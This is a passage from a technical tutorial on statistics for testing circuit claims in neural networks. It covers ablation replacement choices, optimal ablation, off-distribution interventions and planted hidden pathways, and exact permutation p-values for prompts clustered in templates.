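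Rozenfeld's remedy is to draw only within a group. For a model of French motor insurance claims, this meant comparing each driver with others of the same age. The change mattered mainly for the driver's bonus-malus score, a risk rating closely tied to age. But comparisons within an age group can't show how much age itself contributes. To recover that, Rozenfeld had to also assume that age influences the score. Likewise, if every donor shares the claimed property with the current prompt, the test can't show whether the component passes that property on.

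Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional draws, or retraining the model without the feature. Retraining doesn't help test a circuit claim, because the retrained network is a different network. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that conditional draws lower the importance of correlated features relative to their coefficients. For a linear model, the conditional score is proportional to the variance a feature has left once the others are known. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance is left, and the score shrinks in proportion. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) makes the same criticism, that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated variables.

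Two redundant components can therefore both look unimportant. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated features together, and a tester can likewise ablate correlated components together.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that estimates based on marginal permutation need an extra condition, called support positivity, because a model that fits real data well may fit badly on the new combinations of values that permutation creates. Conditional sampling doesn't need this condition because it preserves the data distribution. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a test of whether extrapolation has made permutation scores unreliable. The next section covers such checks for networks.

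Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose several ways to restrict the shuffling. One works as follows:

1. Convert each feature to a normal scale, so that its lowest values become the lowest values of a standard normal variable, and so on.
2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others, and compute the residuals (the parts that the prediction misses).
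3. Shuffle only the residuals among the observations.
4. Add them back to the predictions and convert the result to the original scale.

The new values can't go outside the feature's observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new data have the same distribution as the original if the features follow a Gaussian copula, that is, if they are jointly normal after the conversion in step 1. A network's activations may not meet this condition. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, lists other conditional samplers, including one based on trees.

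The paper also proves that restricting the shuffling changes the quantity being estimated. For squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, the unrestricted permutation score is twice an index that equals zero only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. The restricted score is twice the average variance left in the output once all the other features are known. In the two-activation example, these indices are 2.25 and 0.81, and when the activations always agree, they are 2.25 and 0. A tester who wants to know whether the network depends on a component at all could therefore get the wrong answer from a restricted permutation.

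### Conditioning inside a network

Activations depend on each other much more strongly than the features in most datasets do. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine any one neuron's value. This causes problems for both marginal and conditional resampling.

Changing one activation almost always produces a combination that the network never reaches by itself. Testers who had to avoid all such combinations could ablate almost nothing. Resampling an activation conditional on all the others would return almost exactly its original value, so every component would look unimportant, as the second activation did when the two always agreed.

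Testers therefore have to condition on only some of the variables, and they need to justify which ones as carefully as they justify the null hypothesis. They should exclude later components that receive the ablated activation, because the original values of those components contain information about the activation the tester is trying to remove. The conditional randomization test, covered in a later section, also depends on a correctly specified conditional distribution.

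Paired counterfactual prompts avoid the need to model a distribution. For the greater-than task, researchers change only the start year, to one ending in 01, which makes every continuation equally valid. The replacement activation then fits its surroundings but still depends on the current prompt. Li and Janson warn that it may pass on useful information about that prompt, and that for some tasks nobody can construct a suitable pair.

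The exact choice of pair may affect the circuit's size more than its mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for the circuit that ESM-3, a protein language model, uses to identify repeated sequences. It compared four ways of altering the sequence and concluded that they affected how compact the circuit was more than its mechanism.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose a way to choose the constant. They first distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information about the current input, and spoofing, which adds false information. The false information either makes the network treat the input as a different one or conflicts with what the other components pass on.

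Suppose a classifier relies entirely on one component to distinguish two equally common inputs. Without the component's information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, and the resulting loss of log 2, or about 0.69, reflects the value of that information. If the tester instead inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and its infinite loss does not reflect that value.

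Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the input. Zero, mean and marginal resample ablation are total in this sense, while paired counterfactuals and conditional draws are partial. Optimal ablation sets the component to the constant with the lowest expected loss:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[D(X, a)]

Here D measures how far the ablated network's predictions are from the full network's. The circuit experiments use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

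No total ablation can have a lower expected loss than this one. To see why, let g(a) = E[D(X, a)] be the expected loss when the component is fixed at a, and let R be the random replacement in some other total ablation. Because R is independent of X, the expected loss in the runs where R equals a is g(a). The overall expected loss is therefore E[g(R)], an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). For example, if three equally common donor activations have expected losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, resampling among them has an expected loss of 0.6. Always using the first donor's activation reduces this to 0.2, and the best constant may have an even lower loss.

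If zero, mean or marginal resample ablation gives a higher loss than optimal ablation, missing information can't explain the excess, because the constant used in optimal ablation carries no information about the input either. The excess is often large. For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling.

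It does not settle the dispute between marginal and conditional draws, because the proof requires independence from the input. We can see this by writing the disagreement term in the two-activation example as 3(1 − a₁a₂)/2, which also allows values between −1 and +1. The best constant for the second activation is then 0, and the expected squared changes are:

| Replacement for the second activation | Activations agree 90% of the time | Activations always agree |
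|---|---|---|
| Marginal draw | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Optimal constant | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Conditional draw | 1.62 | 0 |

Optimal ablation reduces the damage but still assigns importance to a fully redundant activation. The constant it substitutes is also a value the activation never takes naturally.

The proof also doesn't show that the lowest loss is the right measure of importance. Li and Janson assume it is, because they want to know the best performance the network could have achieved without the component. They admit that a fitted constant might trigger a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. But the IOI circuit's backup name movers are such a mechanism, so the possibility deserves more weight than they give it.

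For whole circuits, Li and Janson fitted the constants and searched for the circuit at the same time. At 1,000 edges on IOI, their circuits had 32% lower loss than the best ones they found with paired counterfactuals, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. The manual IOI circuit also looked much better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the manual one, whereas with each of the other methods, smaller circuits had 84% to 85% lower loss. They argue that this supports their method, since the manual circuit came from careful study and probably contains the important components. That argument assumes the manual circuit is right, so the same result can't also be used as evidence for the circuit.

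Because the constants are fitted, the tester should fit and score them on different prompts. The tester also needs to refit them for each set of ablated components. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead computes one vector for each component in advance and reuses it throughout circuit discovery. Each vector is fitted for ablating that component alone, so it isn't guaranteed to give the lowest loss when a search ablates many components together.

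### How much the choice changes a circuit's score

Miller and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence on circuits in 2024, when they compared the procedures behind seven published studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every token position gave lower scores than ablating only the positions outside the claimed circuit. Ablating edges instead of whole components gave much higher scores. Ablating edges at specific positions, which was closest to the original claim, gave a median score well over 100%.

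The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. This is consistent with the difference between the two methods, because a mean over one prompt is a resampled activation.

Miller and colleagues also showed that the choice of replacement can determine which circuit is correct. In the compiled network that computes the proportion of x tokens, one edge carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. An earlier study had run three discovery algorithms with resampling but compared their results with the circuit for zero ablation, and none of them fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for the algorithms and the reference circuit, and made all three algorithms work on edges,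 all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with optimal ablation included. A score of 1 means the circuit has the same average logit difference as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP-IG are automated discovery methods.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
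|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, manual | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The Edge Pruning circuit looks almost perfect under resampling but overshoots the full model by 49% under mean ablation. Both manual circuits score lowest under resampling, but the EAP-IG docstring circuit does worse under mean ablation. Zhang and colleagues selected that circuit by its score under resampling, which may explain the difference. A tester therefore can't assume that one replacement is always stricter.

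The replacement also affects which of the model's mistakes a circuit reproduces. The manual IOI circuit gave the same wrong answer as the model on 15% of the model's errors under mean ablation and on 41% under resampling. But its agreement with the model on prompts the model gets right fell from 99.5% to 91.2%. There are only two candidate names, so a circuit that chooses the wrong one more often will match more errors by accident. In a related check, Zhang and colleagues found that shifting the logits towards the wrong name reproduced at least as many errors as choosing replacements to match those errors.

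A circuit found with one type of replacement activation can fail completely with another. *Circuit Condensation* used activations from paired prompts. When it rescored two of its docstring circuits with mean ablation, their accuracy was 0.00, while that of a third, from a different model, was 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges ablated. Gao and colleagues found that paired prompts made good scores much easier to get, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. Resampling from the full distribution was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and they settled on mean ablation as a compromise.

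The choice of replacement often matters less when the tester removes only a few components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of the data. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small was the most important component for recalling facts, whether it used zero ablation, mean ablation or swapped activations.

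Rankings of single heads can still depend on the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the backup heads for IOI by ablating one head at a time. It scored rankings by the area under the curve, the probability that a true backup head ranks above a non-backup head (0.5 for guessing). This method scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with means. The paper's own ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every replacement it tried, so much of the apparent sensitivity came from ablating heads one at a time.

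When a test ablates most of the network, the tester should choose the replacement method before scoring and also report the result under at least one other method. Two circuits' scores are comparable only if the tester used the same method for both.

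## Checking whether the intervention leaves the natural range

An ablation usually puts the network into a state that no natural input produces, whichever replacement the tester chooses. This does not affect the test's error rate. If patching a component on 200 random prompts changes the answer far more often than patching control components does, a small p-value correctly supports the claim that this intervention changes the output.

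The tester usually wants to conclude that the network relies on the component when it processes natural inputs, but the p-value does not justify that conclusion. If the patch affects the output through a pathway that the network never uses without intervention, testing 200,000 prompts will lead to the same wrong conclusion as testing 200, because more data reduces random error and this error is systematic.

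### Two ways to be misled

An off-distribution state can activate a path that natural inputs don't use. The intervention then produces the predicted answer, and the tester attributes it to the wrong mechanism.

The opposite mistake is to judge an irrelevant component vital because removing it disrupts later layers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an extreme case in Llama 2, where a few activations are far larger than the rest but vary little relative to their average, so they act as constant biases. Setting them to zero made the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rise enormously. Zero ablation therefore makes these activations look indispensable, even though activations that barely vary can carry very little information about the current prompt.

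An intervention that leaves the natural range can also make the circuit it identifies larger. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation to maintain good performance. According to the paper, this happens because zeroing an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers off-distribution. Some components may therefore be in the circuit only because they keep the later layers' input normal.

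Miller and colleagues say that Gaussian noise on the token embeddings is among the replacements that can take a model far from its usual states, and that mean and resampled activations stay closer to those states. Resampling can still take the model outside them, however, by making components contradict each other. Li and Janson point out that training never required the network to behave sensibly in such cases.

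### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that leaving the natural range is hard to avoid. If the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. They prove that a box with sides parallel to the axes is the only convex shape for which this cannot happen.

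They then tested three common interventions in language models: adding the average difference in activations between two conditions, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction or subspace so that swapping it between two inputs changes the model's answer as a hypothesis predicts. They compared altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is how far one cloud of points has to move to become the other. For all three interventions, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

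Divergence can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing later changes. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under the intervention. Their example is a small network that predicts class A whenever the sum of three hidden units is positive. There are two kinds of input in each class, and the tester adds the average difference between the classes to the class B activations:

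| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch turns every B into an A, so a test based on the output would record a perfect success rate. But the patch works on the first kind of B only through unit 3, which no natural input activates.

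Grant and colleagues note that this success disappears if the tester moves the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. That remedy is too strict here, because it moves the second kind of B to the same point, the average of the two kinds of A, which the network does not classify as A. The second kind of B therefore fails as well, although it had used a unit that class A also uses.

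A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a class C and a context term to the network. The network classifies the patched input as A when the context term is below 0.75 and as C when it is above, but it classifies an unpatched B as C only once the term passes 1.25. They therefore recommend repeating an intervention in different contexts.

Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a direction can control the answer, a hidden pathway does not undermine that claim. Grant and colleagues also reduced divergence by training DAS to stay close to natural activations, without losing accuracy, but they warned that a smaller divergence does not rule out an active hidden pathway. They did not resolve how to tell harmful divergences from harmless ones.

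### A patch that works through a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how to construct a pernicious case. They patch a single direction of an activation and leave the rest alone. The trick is to add together two unrelated directions:

- A disconnected direction, which differs between the two prompts but which all later layers ignore.
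- A dormant direction, which is the same for both prompts but would affect the output if it changed.

A patch along the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions takes the difference between the prompts from the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one. In their toy network, an input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value is disconnected because it has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant because it is zero on all natural inputs. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the sum of the first two directions changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patched direction carried the input.

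They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look there for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and repeated the search in the residual stream after the layer. The figures give the fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value, so above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average:

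| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part is disconnected only from the three name movers' attention queries. The three patches give similar results there, whereas most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that cannot influence the output. The researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is poor evidence about what the MLP has learned. They expect such directions to exist in most MLPs between two communicating components.

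Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and call these results facts about the geometry of the network. Their best argument is that the middle row's check can reject a faithful direction. They apply it to the toy network's third hidden value, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of the input. Without its disconnected part, this direction keeps only 20% of its effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

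They also object to the measure. The 46.7% fall in logit difference changed the predicted name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they count as finding nothing. A fall of about 50% can mean as little as the right name's probability dropping from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components in a circuit often carry the same signal, so a component that shifts half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

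Wu and colleagues' argument does not explain the last row, although they are right that removing the disconnected part does not settle the question. Patching the whole MLP inserts an activation that the MLP does produce on the other prompt, and the logit difference rose slightly. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two signals that cancel out, which would also fit this result, but they think this is unlikely to be common. The data support the claim that patching this direction lowers the logit difference by 47%, but not the claim that the MLP in layer 8 passes on the order of the names.

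### Pathways planted in four models

The dispute was hard to resolve because nobody knows which of a real model's responses come from its natural mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

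Each planted unit watches one direction in the input to a later MLP layer. It fires only if the value along that direction exceeds the highest value on any benchmark prompt by a small margin. The units are therefore silent on all those prompts and leave the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention can set them off. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions:

- Silent: new units that act directly on the answer.
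- Hijack: the units drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed: they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: they drive 128 existing neurons, each clipped to its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural.

To label each intervention, they ran it a second time with the planted units switched off. They called it a wrong-mechanism success if it had produced the intended answer the first time but not the second. They made 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including whole-activation patches, mean differences of various sizes and several forms of DAS.

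Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from natural activations at the patched site identifies the wrong-mechanism successes. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the plane through neighbouring natural activations both had an area under the curve (AUROC, 0.5 for guessing) between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. They suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger change.

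A tester can't simply reverse the rule, because the same measures scored 0.47 to 0.62 for "is" and "are" in the two Pythia models. Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between activations, scored 0.28 to 0.82 across all models and tasks. Grant and colleagues suggested adding the unnatural part of an activation to natural prompts and looking for changes in the output. This rough test scored 0.23 to 0.87.

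A distance measure can seem useful when it is validated on failed interventions as well as successful ones, yet fail on the successful interventions that are used as evidence. When Liu and Chen included failed interventions, nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.53 to 0.84 at detecting interventions in which the planted pathway supplied over half of the decision margin.

DAS was especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the gender task, when it was trained on a model with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through them. On the "is"/"are" task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2 small, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on the gender task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the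 directions that carried the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes on that task used the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Because the patched activation itself reveals so little, Liu and Chen test what happens after it. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each MLP neuron in the later layers and each answer, record the range from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile of its activation at the final token.
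2. Apply the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference.
3. Apply it again, but move every later neuron that is outside its range for that answer to the nearest end of the range. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped output of the ones before it.
4. Take the part of the logit difference that has disappeared and divide it by the typical (median) size of the logit difference on natural prompts. If the logit difference has not shrunk, the score is zero.

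Suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 4 in favour of "are", clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical size of the difference on natural prompts is 3. The score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, so unnatural activity added as much to the logit difference as a typical natural prompt produces. A divergence that has no effect on later layers scores zero, however large it is. The method requires natural prompts sorted by answer, but it doesn't require knowing which interventions are wrong.

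For the silent, hijack and distributed versions, clamping separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. It did much worse on in-range pathways, where no single neuron leaves its range. Liu and Chen therefore tried first projecting each layer's activation onto the local pattern formed by its 30 nearest natural neighbours. The results on the gender task were:

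| Model | Nearest-neighbour distance, all versions | Clamping, first three versions | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Projection raised the in-range score for "is" and "are" from 0.63–0.65 to 0.75–0.85 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 small, clamping alone reached 0.94.

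The high scores should be discounted somewhat. A silent unit's natural range is just zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat the first three versions as a sanity check and the in-range version as the real test. The scores are also averages over configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions, the scores for GPT-2 small on the gender task fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. Rerunning one configuration with the same seed on different hardware lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

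### The same check on unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied clamping to the four models without planted pathways and added the IOI task for all but Pythia-1.4B. For whole-activation patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes had a score above 1 in any model and task.

They also barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the variation, which should force it towards any hidden pathways. With one main direction excluded, it succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes scored above 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on "is" and "are" scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task. All of these came from interventions at the final token and involved naturally active neurons that the intervention drove outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism without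 a planted pathway to switch off.

These low rates do not settle the argument between Makelov and Wu, because Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had also found faithful directions. The disputed direction was in the hidden activations of an MLP, which Liu and Chen did not patch in this check.

In a positive control with the same cut-off of 1, clamping caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathway was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when the pathway was in-range. The check clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can also miss a pathway that runs through attention or other positions. In the two largest models, it covered only every second layer. It can give false alarms too, because later components may compensate for the clamping itself.

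### What a tester can do now

A tester should report how far the altered activations are from natural ones and, for comparison, how much natural activations differ from each other. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for three kinds of intervention on the language model Gemma 3. The altered activations had cosine similarities above 0.99 to the originals and norms 0.91 to 1.10 times the originals' norms. Across 3,000 trials, the middle 90% of pairs of natural activations had similarities from 0.997 to 1.000 and norm ratios from 0.90 to 1.11.

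The paper describes both measures as well within the natural range, but a similarity of 0.992 would satisfy "above 0.99" and still be lower than that of 95% of natural pairs. The paper also argues that unnatural activations can't explain its results, because the divergence was similar at every token position while the effect was specific to one. This is good evidence against general disruption, but it doesn't exclude a hidden pathway that starts at that position, the kind of pathway that distance measures failed to detect in the planted models.

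Distance should not be the basis for deciding which results to trust. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for interpreting the reward models used to train language models, flags patches with a large Mahalanobis distance. It labels them harmless if they have little effect on the output and pernicious if they have a large one. But patching a component that matters should have a large effect, so this rule will label some patches of real mechanisms pernicious. It will also miss any patch that succeeds through a hidden pathway while staying close to natural activations.

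Comparing results across replacement distributions is a further check that takes little extra work. An effect that appears under only one distribution may come from the way that replacement disturbs later layers. Agreement across distributions does not rule out this problem, because several replacements can activate the same hidden pathway.

For the interventions that carry the main claim, the tester can run the clamping test, with ranges taken from prompts that the experiment does not otherwise use. Liu and Chen took theirs from the prompts they intervened on and acknowledge that a separate set would be stricter. A planted positive control then shows what a clean result is worth:

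1. Plant silent pathways in a copy of the network, some visible in single neurons and some in-range, and confirm that its answers on natural prompts do not change.
2. Repeat the study's interventions on the copy, and switch the pathways off to find the wrong-mechanism successes.
3. Record what share of them the clamping test catches, separately for each kind of pathway.

If the test flags none of 300 independent successes in the original network, the 95% upper limit on the rate of flagged successes is about 1%. If the test caught 90% of the visible planted cases, and real ones are as easy to catch, at most about 1.1% of the successes depend on a pathway of that kind. If it caught 2.6% of the in-range cases, up to 38% of the successes could depend on an in-range pathway.

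## Computing valid p-values and intervals from repeated runs

The 1% limit in the last example holds only if the 300 successes are independent. If the 300 prompts came from ten sentence templates, the true limit could be much higher. Every p-value and confidence interval depends on assumptions such as independence, and ablation experiments often violate them.

### When a randomization test is exact

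A randomization test compares the observed statistic with the values it takes after changes to the data that would not affect its distribution if the null hypothesis were true. The permutation test on eight scores changed the labels, but with paired data the tester can change the signs of the differences instead. Suppose a tester scores two rival circuits on the same prompts and records the difference for each prompt. If the differences are independent and each was equally likely to have had the opposite sign, flipping any of the signs does not change their joint distribution.

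Hemerik and Goeman stress that the permitted changes must form a group, which means that:

- Leaving the data as they are counts as one of the changes.
- For every change, the set contains another that reverses it.
- Making two of the changes in a row has the same result as making a single one from the set.

Sign flips and relabellings meet all three conditions, so the collection of rearranged datasets is the same whichever of them the experiment produced. Under the null hypothesis, each was equally likely to be the observed dataset, so the observed statistic is among the top 5% of the collection's statistics at most 5% of the time.

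Some researchers have used only balanced permutations, in which each new group takes half its members from each original group. These permutations do not form a group in the mathematical sense. In the earlier example, the BABA scores were 106, 98, 94 and 86, and the ABBA scores were 90, 81, 78 and 71. There are 36 balanced relabellings, and the largest sum among them is 106 + 98 + 90 + 81 = 375, which is below the observed 384. The tester would also count the original labelling and report p = 1/37, or 0.027.

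If word order has no effect, all 70 possible labellings of these scores were equally likely. Three of them have sums (388, 384 and 380) higher than those of all 36 of their own balanced relabellings. The tester would therefore get p = 0.027 or lower 4.3% of the time (3 in 70).

A Monte Carlo test is exact because the tester draws new values from the null distribution itself, so the observed value is exchangeable with the drawn ones if the null hypothesis is true. Comparing a trained network to networks with random weights is such a test only if the tester repeats the whole search in each network. Otherwise, the scores are not exchangeable even if training made no difference.

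### Why the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1)

Suppose the tester makes m random draws, and b of them give a statistic at least as large as the observed one. Under the null hypothesis, and without ties, the observed value is equally likely to be in any of the m + 1 positions when all the values are ranked. The probability that at most b draws beat it is therefore

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

The added 1 counts the original data. Hemerik and Goeman prove that a test using random transformations from a group remains valid if the tester includes the original data among the transformed datasets.

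Many programs report b/m instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is wrong even though b/m is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that unlimited draws would give. Under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. The probability that b/m is at most α is therefore (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. This is usually more than α at the levels that testers use:

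| Draws | Intended level | False rejection rate with b/m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.035% | 0.1% |

The last row uses the significance level that each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads gets if the tester divides 5% among them. The error is small in absolute terms, but it nearly triples the false rejection rate.

The problem gets worse with more tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. Testing the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small the same way would produce about 32 "significant" edges even if none mattered.

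With the correct formula, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(m + 1), so a tester needs at least 2,879 draws for any of the 144 heads to reach the 0.035% level. Using too few draws reduces power but does not produce extra false rejections.

The formula slightly overstates the p-value when the tester draws relabellings with replacement, because some draws may repeat the original labelling. For two groups of five and 100 draws, none of which reaches the observed value, the formula gives 0.0099 and the exact p-value is 0.0080. Phipson and Smyth provide software for the exact value, but the difference is negligible when there are many more possible relabellings than draws.

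### Fifteen templates are not 1,500 observations

Phipson and Smyth also point out that permutation assumes the permuted items are independent. Prompts from the same template share their wording, length and word order, so an ablation with an unusually large effect on one will probably have a large effect on the others.

Suppose a tester compares two circuits on 1,500 prompts, 100 from each of 15 templates. In these invented data, the first circuit recovers 0.3 more of the logit difference on average in ten templates and 0.3 less in the other five. Within each template, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The first circuit's average advantage is 0.1. The tester can flip signs and bootstrap (resample the data with replacement to see how much the average varies) using either prompts or whole templates:

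| Unit | One-sided p-value | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.0001 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Template | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.22 |

For the first row, the tester flips the sign of each prompt's difference separately. None of 9,999 random sets of flips gives an average as high as 0.1, so p is 1/10,000. For the second row, the tester flips all 100 differences from a template together. Of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to do this, 4,944 give an average of at least 0.1. The template bootstrap likewise draws 15 templates with replacement and keeps all the prompts from each.

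The general formula is that n prompts, with k from each template, carry as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent prompts, where ρ is the correlation between prompts from the same template. In the example ρ is about 0.25, so the 1,500 prompts are worth about 58. With ρ = 0.01 they would be worth 754, and with ρ = 1 only 15.

The right row depends on the claim. If the claim covers only sentences that these 15 templates can produce, prompts are the right unit and the narrow interval is valid. Papers usually make a broader claim, about indirect object identification in English. For that claim, the templates are the sample, and the data do not show that either circuit is better.

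The number of templates also limits how small the p-value can be. With four templates there are only 16 ways to flip the signs, so the one-sided p-value can't be below 1/16, or 0.0625. Writing a fifth template would help more than generating another thousand prompts from the first four.

Other shared elements cause the same problem. For example, if every prompt takes its replacement activations from the same donor, an unusual donor shifts all the scores at once. A tester who makes many replacement draws for each prompt should average them within each prompt before running the test.

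Phipson and Smyth recommend permuting samples instead of genes, because genes are seldom independent. In an ablation study, the prompts correspond to samples and the heads to genes. Pandey's layer-stratified test shuffles heads within each layer, so it assumes that those heads are interchangeable. An overlap of 13 out of 15 probably doesn't depend on that assumption, but a borderline result might.

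### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts and gets p = 0.08, then runs 100 more and gets p = 0.04. The second p-value is not valid because the tester would have stopped after the first 100 prompts if that result had been significant, so the tester had two chances to reject a true null hypothesis.

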